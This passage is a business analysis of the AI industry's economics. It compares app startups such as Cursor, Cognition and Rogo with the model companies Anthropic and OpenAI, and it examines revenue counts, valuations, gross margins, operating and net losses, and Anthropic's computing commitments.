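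If xAI was still in the count in May, The Information must still have been counting only part of its revenue. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) describes SpaceX's AI division as the former xAI. The division had second-quarter revenue of $2.56 billion, or $10.2 billion annualized, which is more than all 32 companies had combined. Most of the difference presumably comes from advertising on X and leasing out computing capacity, which are not sales of AI models.

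The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere also fit the definition. Both train language models and sell them mainly to businesses. AIMultiple puts Mistral's revenue at $400 million and Cohere's at $240 million. Companies with that much revenue would normally appear on a list of leading startups, but no account of the May article mentions either. If the analysis included both, they had about 7% of the $8.8 billion. AIMultiple thinks general-purpose model companies of their size are in the hardest position in this part of the market because they have neither a major cloud company selling their models nor a popular consumer product.

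These are the latest figures for each company, apart from xAI, whose sales SpaceX doesn't report separately:

| Company | Product | Annualized revenue | Date | Source | In the count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Code editor | about $4 billion | June 2026 | ABI Research | Yes |
| Cognition | Coding agent | over $1.4 billion | December 2026 | Cognition | Yes |
| Perplexity | Search | just over $1 billion | November 2026 | Eastmoney | Yes |
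| ElevenLabs | Voice | over $500 million | May 2026 | Hwang | Yes |
| Midjourney | Images | $500 million | by February 2026 | *The AI Leaderboard* | In the previous edition |
| Mistral | Language models | $400 million | undated | AIMultiple | Unconfirmed |
| Cohere | Language models | $240 million | undated | AIMultiple | Unconfirmed |
| Suno | Music | over $200 million | early 2026 | DigitalToday | In the previous edition |
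| Lovable | Websites and apps | $200 million | by February 2026 | *The AI Leaderboard* | In the previous edition |
| OpenEvidence | Medical answers | $150 million | end of 2025 | DigitalToday | Unconfirmed |

The older figures are probably well below current revenue. Some of the 32 have kept up with the leaders since May, according to the newer figures available. Cognition's revenue has grown 2.8-fold in about six months and Perplexity's up to twofold, while the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew about 1.8-fold between the May count and the end of October. But Cognition and Perplexity are two of the strongest companies in the group, and companies that are doing badly seldom announce their revenue.

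### The AI 100

*The AI 100* (2026), a November ranking by the startup newsletter Newcomer and the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, ranks the private AI companies they judged most promising, mostly by value. They weighed revenue, valuation and market share alongside less measurable qualities such as people and culture, and they call the result "part art, part science". Anthropic, then a week away from its stock market listing, came first and OpenAI second. Cognition was sixth and ElevenLabs tenth. Perplexity didn't make the top ten, and Cursor no longer qualified because it was by then part of a listed company.

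The list is based on a far broader definition of an AI company than The Information's. Databricks (data software), Stripe (payments) and Waymo (robotaxis) ranked third to fifth, and all three were in business long before ChatGPT. Newcomer and Bessemer classify Stripe as an AI application, and its $159 billion valuation is about a quarter of the $629 billion that Buchanan gives for the list's 40 application companies. That total is a better measure of how much investors value AI apps with Stripe removed.

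Anthropic and OpenAI also dominate this wider field, with valuations of $965 billion and $852 billion that make up half of the list's $3.6 trillion. Buchanan reports that nine AI labs account for 55% of the total, so the other seven are together worth only about $157 billion, roughly twice Cognition's current valuation. A week later, Anthropic began trading at about $1.5 trillion, which would raise the two leaders' share to 57%.

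Investors valued the companies on the list at an average of 57 times their annual recurring revenue, compared with 34 times at the 2021 peak of Bessemer's earlier ranking of cloud software companies. Buchanan considers the higher multiple more reasonable given that average revenue on the new list had grown 480%. Cognition was valued at 53 times revenue in September, close to the average. Cursor sold for a much lower multiple, although it was the largest app startup.

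Bessemer also has money at stake, because it invested in Cognition's September round. Two months later, its list ranked Cognition, then worth $48 billion, above the defense company Anduril at $90 billion and the payments company Ramp at $60 billion. The list tags Anduril and Ramp as "high revenue", but not Cognition. The ranking isn't independent evidence of Cognition's quality, though the company's rapid growth may well justify its position. The valuations are more useful evidence because other investors paid those prices too.

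## Whether app startups can hold their ground

The 89% figure bears on a long-running argument among investors over whether the companies that train models or the startups that build products on them will capture most of the value of AI software. According to Hwang, The Information wrote that the leaders' rising share could strengthen the case for the model companies. Evidence from the startups that compete most directly with those companies is mixed. Cursor kept growing but for a time spent more on serving customers than they paid. Rogo, which sells AI to investment banks, doubled its customer count in the months around Anthropic's launch of finance agents.

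### Sequoia's position

Statements by Sequoia Capital's partners support MediaPost's account that the firm favors apps over the accounts from Hwang and The Decoder. Sequoia partner Pat Grady told a gathering in San Francisco that the firm had put "in order of magnitude more dollars" into applications than into model companies, according to Verdict. Sequoia's investments in OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence came to around $150 million.

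Sequoia partner Sonya Huang argued in May 2025 that value was going to applications, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Sonya Huang on AI application layer winners, humanoid robotics timeline* (2025). She thought specialized products, such as Harvey's for lawyers and Sierra's for customer service, were easier to defend than general ones, because customers find it harder to switch once a product is part of their daily work.

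Huang added a caveat about the model companies that may explain the confusion. Product Geeks' *Nature doesn't like vacuum*, a summary of Sequoia's 2025 memo on AI, also says that value will end up with applications, but it describes them as a battleground where model companies increasingly compete. So Sequoia can believe that the money is in apps and still expect OpenAI and Anthropic to win much of it with their own apps.

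Sequoia's investments in early 2026 suggest that it still holds this view, though it may have changed its mind since making these statements, which are older than the May count. It led a $75 million round for Rogo in January, according to Parsers VC, a site that collects startup news, and it led the ElevenLabs round in February. Sequoia profits if apps do well, so its opinion is weak evidence that they will.

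### The arguments for each side

The case for the model companies is that most apps run at least partly on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the two get paid whichever app wins. They can also compete with those apps by selling finished products of their own, and their share of revenue rose in the six months before the May count.

In *The app layer is a trap*, Singh puts the gross margin of AI apps, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product, at between 0% and 30%, compared with about 75% for Nvidia's data center business. He also cites the investor Gavin Baker, who says AI has destroyed value at the application layer on balance, even counting Cursor and Cognition. Baker is presumably weighing the startups' gains against the losses of older software companies. If so, the startups could do well even if he is right.

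*There will be no god model*, by the venture firm Foundation Capital, makes the case for apps. It argues that a model's lead now lasts only months, that open-weight models are closing the gap, and that token prices are falling fast. An app can then use whichever model is cheapest for a job, often without its customers noticing. It also argues that much of business depends on context, trust and relationships, which a smarter model doesn't supply. For example, if a startup has spent a year learning how a hospital approves its purchases, Anthropic would have to learn the same thing from scratch.

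Cheaper models help an app only if it can keep the savings. Suppose a startup charges $100 and pays $50 for the model. If the token price halves, it keeps $75 instead of $50. But its competitors get the same lower price, and one of them may cut what it charges to $75. If the startup has to match that, the customer gets the whole saving. So falling token prices mainly help apps that are hard to replace.

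Anthropic also benefits when app companies succeed, because they buy its tokens. In March 2026 it opened the Claude Marketplace, where large customers can buy other companies' software that runs on Claude.

### How a supplier can squeeze an app

Take a startup that charges $110 for work that uses $100 of Claude tokens at list price. It has a 20% discount, so it pays $80 and keeps $30. Anthropic could put pressure on it in four steps:

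1. **It controls the startup's main cost.** Managers at three software firms said Anthropic ends a customer's discount once the customer reaches the usage limit in its contract, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*, writes, citing The Information. The startup then pays $100 for the same tokens and keeps $10.
2. **It sees demand early.** Anthropic knows how many tokens each customer buys. If several contract-review startups double their orders in a quarter, it can tell that lawyers are paying for contract review without reading a single contract.
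3. **It launches its own product.** The startup's customers can now buy from its supplier.
4. **It undercuts the startup.** If the tokens cost Anthropic $40 to produce, it can charge $70 for the finished work and still keep $30. The startup would lose $30 at that price.

Subscriptions strengthen the last step. Parekh writes that in April 2026, Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. A developer can still use Claude Code for a fixed monthly price, but has to pay for tokens to run a competing agent on the same model.

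The squeeze is weaker when a startup can switch model providers. OpenAI has been cutting prices to catch up with Anthropic, and Spellbook has already moved much of its model spending to OpenAI. But OpenAI also sells finished products, so a startup that switches between the two leaders gets a better price but still relies on a supplier that competes with it. To avoid that, it needs an open-weight model or one of its own.

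### Coding: Claude Code and Cursor

Cursor estimated that a very heavy user of a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription can use around $5,000 of computing a month, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*. If everyone else on the plan used $100 of computing a month, Anthropic would break even with about one such user in every 49 subscribers. The estimate is rough because Cursor is a competitor and can't see Anthropic's costs, but it explains why matching the offer would be ruinous for a startup that rents its models.

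Cursor's gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, Palazzolo and Cory Weinberg reported in The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin*. It spent $123 to deliver every $100 of sales. If its annualized revenue averaged $1.3 billion that quarter, it lost about $75 million before paying for salaries or offices.

By April Cursor's margin was slightly positive. Sacra attributes the improvement to Cursor's own Composer model and to sending more work to cheaper models. Cursor was making money on large companies, which supplied about 60% of its revenue, and losing money on individual developers. This fits the squeeze, since individuals can easily compare Cursor with a $200 Claude Code plan, while large companies also pay for features such as security controls and support.

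The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Palazzolo and Weinberg name Cursor among the startups that book part of their model costs as marketing. Suppose a company with $100 of sales spends $108 on computing and books $10 of that as marketing. It reports a gross margin of 2%, but the margin would be minus 8% if it counted all the computing as a cost of sales.

These margins also cast doubt on Exponential View's example, in which Cursor keeps $40 of every $100 after paying the model companies. Either the example describes an unusually profitable customer, or Cursor had large computing costs besides those fees.

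Cursor responded as optimists about apps would predict. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, rivaled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding for a lower price. Cursor is now training new models from scratch, but on SpaceX's computers. An app startup could escape part of the squeeze by using cheaper models, but Cursor needed a much richer partner to go further.

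IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor as turning access to models into a competitive instrument. The decision probably did limited damage to Cursor. Cursor said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, and IDC notes that developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts. Hours after the announcement, Anthropic said it planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, Euronext reported. Having two rival suppliers protected Cursor, but Anthropic's help also made it more dependent on a company whose own coding tool, Claude Code, competes with it.

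Cursor kept growing despite competition from Claude Code, and its owners sold it for $60 billion. But that competition made its business much less profitable, and Cursor no longer competes as an independent startup. Cognition still does, but The Information's headline *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* suggests that growth in this market remains expensive.

### Finance: Rogo, Hebbia and Claude

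Rogo and Hebbia sell software that does the work of junior bankers and analysts, such as finding figures, updating spreadsheets and drafting presentations. The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* describes "nagging doubts" about whether Anthropic and OpenAI will wipe out such startups. Anthropic added agents for financial services in May 2026.

Rogo looks easy to bypass. It uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic and financial data from Capital IQ and PitchBook, and its customers do the work in Microsoft's Excel and PowerPoint, according to 华尔街见闻's *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. It has grown quickly all the same:

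| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | 150 | over 300 |
| Users | over 25,000 | over 40,000 |
| Average users per institution | about 170 | about 130 |

The falling average suggests that newer customers are smaller or start with fewer seats. Rogo charges by the seat, so its revenue growth was probably closer to the roughly 60% growth in users than to the growth in customers. The figures don't show how much of the growth came after May, when Anthropic released its agents.

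Investors valued Rogo at $750 million in January and $2 billion in April. The April valuation works out to between $50,000 and $80,000 per user, which makes sense only if banks keep their seats for years and pay a lot for them.

Rogo sends former bankers and engineers to set up its software inside each bank. It installed about 600 seats at the investment bank Baird, and after a few months staff were running around 10,000 automated tasks a week, or about 17 per seat. Rogo and its customers built more than 2,450 custom agents in one week in July. This work is slow, expensive and closer to consulting than to selling software, but it also makes Rogo harder to remove.

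Rogo's chief executive, Gabe Stengel, says the model companies will never want to do some of what banks need. 华尔街见闻's *华尔街最火的“金融AI”创始人* reports two of his examples: software that controls and records who sees secret information that could move a share price, and data rooms, the secure online spaces where the two sides of a merger exchange documents. He thinks such niches could support $5 billion of revenue, which he considers too little to interest Anthropic.

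That comparison makes app startups look safer than they are. Five billion dollars is about 6% of Anthropic's October run rate and twice what Claude Code was bringing in that February. Anthropic has already shown it wants finance customers. Stengel is more convincing about data rooms and compliance, where having the better model gives a general-purpose model company little advantage.

Data gives startups less protection in finance than the general case for apps suggests, because they mostly don't own it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) reports that data companies sell to both the model companies and specialized startups, so they earn money whoever wins. Rogo, one of these startups, has the customer relationship and detailed knowledge of how each bank works. Some customers have also become shareholders. Citi, Barclays and BNP Paribas were among the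 banks that recently invested about $30 million in it.

Less evidence is available for Hebbia. BriefGlance's *Hebbia's 373% EMEA Growth Signals AI's Deep Dive into Finance* (2026) reports that the company's revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose 373% in a year, but gives no amount. Hebbia's last known total was $13 million of annual recurring revenue in mid-2024. The regional figure came out in March, before Anthropic released its finance agents, so it can't show how Hebbia has coped with them.

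### Does Anthropic keep its best technology for itself?

By June 2026 Anthropic had introduced 13 tools for particular industries or kinds of work, including Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business. It used to warn customers before launching products that might compete with theirs but no longer always does, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders*, which summarizes a report in The Information. That week, Anthropic said it would reduce the performance of one of its Mythos models when customers used it to develop their own AI software or hardware.

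Some investors have even warned developers that Anthropic may reserve its most advanced technology for its own competing apps, according to 龙's August article *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, which also draws on The Information. For example, Anthropic deliberately weakened its Fable model for cybersecurity tasks, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to apply such limits when it uses a model in its own products.

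The same restriction can serve both safety and commerce. The Trump administration has pressed both companies to release some new models in stages, so that criminals don't get them first. Both companies also worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on their models' answers. A startup falls behind if it gets a weaker model or gets a new one a month late, and it can't tell whether the decision was made for safety or commerce.

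Anthropic has given only partial answers in public. It did not immediately respond to PYMNTS in June. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported growing resentment of the company in Silicon Valley, according to 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026). A spokesperson said Anthropic's measures were necessary to keep its models safe and to stop adversaries from using them to create serious risks. That may justify limits on a model, but it doesn't address a complaint from Dylan Field, chief executive of the design software company Figma. After Anthropic launched Claude Design in April, Field said the company, a Figma partner, had not always been candid in its communications.

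Anthropic acknowledged on 26 October, the day it published its share filing, that it may compete with app startups "from time to time" in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026). Thirteen tools between early 2025 and May 2026 is about one every five weeks.

None of these reports identifies a model that Anthropic has withheld from app startups for purely commercial reasons. Doing so would be costly because pay-by-use sales supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and 龙 notes that cutting off competitors could bring a large antitrust investigation. Anthropic is more likely to put gradual pressure on startups through prices, timing and quality limits, which would be much harder for an outsider to prove.

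### What buyers' spending shows

Companies use Zip's software to request, approve and track purchases. AI providers accounted for 8% of spending by Zip's customers, according to The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software Budgets*. The article presents this as evidence that companies are moving money from traditional software to AI.

Zip's 8% figure shows little about how model companies compare with app startups, because its group of AI providers includes Cursor and Sierra as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The figure would be the same whether OpenAI and Anthropic received seven points of it or four. Zip's customers are also companies organized enough to use procurement software, so the figure may not hold for small firms.

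*The AI Application Spending Report*, by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, ranks companies separately by what startups spend on their AI products. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places, followed by Replit, a tool for building apps. The two companies therefore lead even on a list of applications, at least among startups, which try new tools earlier than most businesses.

Large companies, however, often favor established software vendors. In a16z's survey *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 65% of enterprises preferred to buy from them when they could, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems. Microsoft's Copilot products led in both workplace chat and coding. This preference threatens both app startups and model companies, and the 89% figure can't reflect it because The Information left Microsoft out.

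### Revenue and value

The May count sorts revenue by company, while the investors are arguing about kinds of product. A ChatGPT subscription is an application sale, but the count credits it to a model company. Consumers supplied a little under 60% of OpenAI's revenue in the spring, or about $18 billion of the $31.2 billion in the May count. With that revenue added to the other 32 companies' $8.8 billion, applications account for about a third of the total rather than 11%. Including Claude Code and business subscriptions to ChatGPT would raise the share further. The same data can therefore support the claim that apps are winning, if apps owned by Anthropic and OpenAI are included.

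Revenue is also a poor measure of how much money a company keeps. At Singh's range of margins, the other 32 companies would have between nothing and $2.6 billion a year left from their $8.8 billion in revenue to pay for staff, research and everything else. A startup can double its revenue and still be worth less if it must pay a growing share of that revenue to a supplier that competes with it.

Investors are paying about three times as much for a dollar of Cognition's revenue as for a dollar of Anthropic's. Anthropic began trading at about 19 times its October run rate, while Cognition's December funding round valued it at 56 times its revenue. Investors accept the higher multiple mostly because they expect Cognition's sales to grow faster from a much smaller base. They are betting that at least one app startup will hold its ground against both leaders, and Cognition will have to earn much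 better margins than Cursor did for that bet to pay off.

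## What the revenue costs to earn

Anthropic took in more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI has been losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. The Decoder's article on The Information's May analysis reported that the two companies together burn more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. That total is about right as an operating loss, but nearly all of it is OpenAI's.

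### Burn, operating loss and net loss

Cash burn is how much more cash a company pays out than it takes in. An operating loss is how much the costs of running the business exceed its revenue, and those costs include non-cash ones such as shares given to employees. A net loss also includes items outside the running of the business, such as interest, taxes and changes in the value of the company's debts.

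Suppose a startup has $100 million in sales, pays $90 million for computers and salaries, and gives its staff $20 million in shares. Its operating loss is $10 million, but its bank balance rises by $10 million. If it also raises the book value of its debts by $50 million, it reports a net loss of $60 million, though its bank balance still rises by $10 million.

Many companies also publish an adjusted operating result that leaves out stock pay and sometimes other charges. The startup's adjusted result would be a $10 million profit.

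### What the $30 billion probably measures

The Decoder gives neither a measure nor a period for the $30 billion. The closest match is the two companies' combined adjusted operating result in 2026, multiplied up to a year:

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined, times four |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | –$0.6 billion | –$7.0 billion | –$30 billion |
| Second | +$2.2 billion | –$10.1 billion | –$32 billion |
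| Third | +$2.5 billion | –$10.9 billion | –$34 billion |

Anthropic's first-quarter figure is its first-half result of $1.62 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) minus its second-quarter result. OpenAI's first-quarter figure is an operating margin of about –122% on $5.7 billion of revenue, which the investor newsletter Augment Pulse attributes to The Information. That margin may include stock pay, which the later ones exclude.

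The match could be a coincidence, and the $30 billion may have been a forecast of cash burn for 2026. If so, Anthropic added nothing to that burn in the first half. Tully reports that its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash and that it spent $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, leaving about $3.45 billion.

By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Rijo. It had therefore used up about $9.5 billion since its founding, less than OpenAI's adjusted loss in the second quarter alone.

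Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million in those six months. Stock pay of $2.2 billion accounts for about half the gap between that loss and its positive cash flow. Much of the rest presumably came from customers who paid in advance and bills Anthropic had not yet paid.

### Training models and running them

Training a model costs the same whether one customer uses it or a million do, and the developer pays before selling anything. Running the finished model for customers, often called serving or inference, costs a little more with every request. Anthropic's expenses for the first half of 2026 show how far apart the two costs are:

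| Expense | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | 15 cents |
| Research and development, including training | $9.7 billion | 60 cents |
| Sales, marketing and partner fees | $3.2 billion | 19 cents |
| Everything else | $1.7 billion | 10 cents |
| Total | $17.0 billion | $1.04 |

The $9.7 billion almost certainly includes researchers' salaries and stock pay. Kahn describes it as computing and infrastructure for research, but that can't be right, because Anthropic's whole computing bill for the half was $8.95 billion.

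Even so, The Decoder's phrase "mostly on training" fits Anthropic. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing bill, and most of the rest presumably went to training and research. Without research spending, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion.

Serving costs have also fallen sharply relative to revenue. Kahn reports that they rose 135% in a year, which puts them at about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, or 88 cents per dollar of revenue.

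Training is a recurring cost for Anthropic because customers move their work when a competitor releases a better model. OpenAI's revenue stalled this fall after one weak release. A model company that stopped training would be very profitable for a few months and then start losing customers.

### Anthropic's one profitable quarter

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, its only profitable quarter out of the past seven, according to MarketWatch.

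| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.39 | –$1.67 billion | –12% |
| Second | $2.08 | +$974 million | 19% |
| Third | $1.72 | –$567 million | 15% |

*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports computing costs of 58% of revenue, which gives the third-quarter ratio. The share was 48% in the second quarter.

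Rijo reports that Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on two items. One was $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations.

The short-term capacity made up about half of the quarter's $9.8 billion computing bill. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) describes this as a scheduling problem, in which customers are ready to buy before the cheaper capacity is available. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the premium, but a 13% premium would account for the whole operating loss. Excluding the donation charge instead would turn the loss into a $1.4 billion profit. Neither the premium nor the donation charge suggests that Anthropic loses money on what it sells.

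### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, five times its revenue. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was a non-cash charge from a rise in the book value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

When Anthropic's value rises, so do its reported losses on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lent Anthropic $1 billion and can take 1% of the company instead of repayment. When Anthropic is worth $100 billion, that right is worth $1 billion. If Anthropic's value rises to $900 billion, the right is worth $9 billion, so the company raises the debt in its accounts by $8 billion and records the increase as a loss.

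The other shareholders bear a cost, because the investor gets $9 billion of shares for $1 billion, but this doesn't reduce the money the company has for salaries and computing. Mowshowitz treats the notes as already converted in practice. These charges should stop once the notes actually become shares.

The operating loss accounts for another $0.7 billion of the net loss, and other non-operating items account for the remaining $7.7 billion. Anthropic can't have paid much of the $7.7 billion in cash either, because interest and taxes count toward operating cash flow, which was positive. Revaluation also caused most of the third-quarter net loss, $21.9 billion of $23.3 billion, according to EconoTimes.

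### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's operating losses are far larger than Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, apparently for 2025, resulting in an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft. OpenAI's net loss was $60.4 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors attributes the difference between the two losses to the same kind of revaluation as Anthropic's.

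The 2026 figures are unaudited and come from press reports about what OpenAI told investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal saw documents showing an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 between those quarters.

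OpenAI made real progress in one quarter, with revenue rising by nearly half while costs excluding stock pay rose about 24%, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. If costs had stayed at that level, OpenAI would have needed slightly more than twice its third-quarter revenue to break even, but its run rate has been flat since September.

Stock pay added $2.6 billion to OpenAI's loss in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which also cites the Journal. That brought the loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue. If the first quarter's margin of –122% already included stock pay, OpenAI's margin worsened from the first quarter to the third.

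OpenAI owes Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, but without those payments its adjusted third-quarter loss would still have been about $8.9 billion. Advertising doesn't yet offset much of that loss. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February and was on track in August to earn $1 billion a year from them, or about $250 million a quarter.

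These are accounting losses, which 金融界 cautions are not the same as cash spent. But OpenAI's adjusted loss already excludes stock pay, its largest known non-cash cost, so its cash burn is probably closer to that loss than Anthropic's first-half cash flow was to its operating loss.

### Anthropic's computing contracts

Anthropic's accounts look better than OpenAI's, but it has promised to buy far more computing than it uses today. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount, about $441 billion. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, a firm that covers private companies' shares, cites a reported contract with xAI that costs $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. That is more than three times Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

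A week later, the amended filing listed a total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of this is for arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on unmet conditions, EconoTimes reports. The total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts. Some contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the machines.

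The payment dates, as MarketWatch gives them, matter more than the total:

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion | $30 billion |

From October 2027, the average yearly payment is well above Anthropic's October 2026 run rate of $81 billion, and most of its customers can cut their spending at short notice. In the filing, as quoted by Kahn, Anthropic acknowledges that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

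Anthropic's other cash costs were running at about $19 billion a year in the third quarter. If those costs stay flat, revenue stays at $81 billion a year, and Anthropic buys no computing outside these contracts, it would fall short by about $7 billion in the first period and $175 billion in the second.

Anthropic could cover that. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, according to Nolan, and its listing raised $81.3 billion. Several years of flat revenue would use up most of what investors have put in, but Anthropic would still have about $45 billion at the end of 2030. If revenue instead settled below about $70 billion a year, the money would run out before then unless Anthropic raised more or ended some contracts, so the immediate danger is a fall in revenue.

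Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, had written that his $1.42 trillion valuation of Anthropic could fall to $1.27 trillion if spending on AI resources exceeded $600 billion before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. The filing lists $447.5 billion in commitments through 2030.

### Whether revenue is outgrowing costs

The optimistic reply is that Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its costs, so today's commitments will look small later. Rijo reports that second-quarter revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier, while computing costs rose 300%. In the third quarter, revenue rose 1,127% and computing costs rose 382%. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the spring of 2026.

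Those comparisons start from a time when Anthropic had little revenue but was already paying for large training runs. In the latest quarter, by contrast, computing costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%. Anthropic spent an extra 32 cents on computing for each extra dollar of revenue from the first quarter to the second, and 79 cents from the second to the third.

Part of that increase should be temporary, if cheaper long-term capacity replaces short-term capacity. Anthropic is moving toward data centers dedicated to its own use and in some cases will buy the chips itself. Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of a data center's cost, so Anthropic's small spending on long-lived assets in the first half is a poor guide to its future spending. According to MarketWatch, Seaport Research analyst Jay Goldberg wrote that the company had used capital efficiently but that this move would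 test it.

If the $69.8 billion due under Anthropic's contracts by September 2027 is its whole computing bill, the company needs about $120 billion of revenue over the twelve months to that date to keep computing at 58% of sales. Revenue would have to grow about 28% a quarter from the September 2026 run rate of $71 billion. It grew 47% in the third quarter, so the optimists could still be right if growth slows further, but not if it stalls as OpenAI's did.
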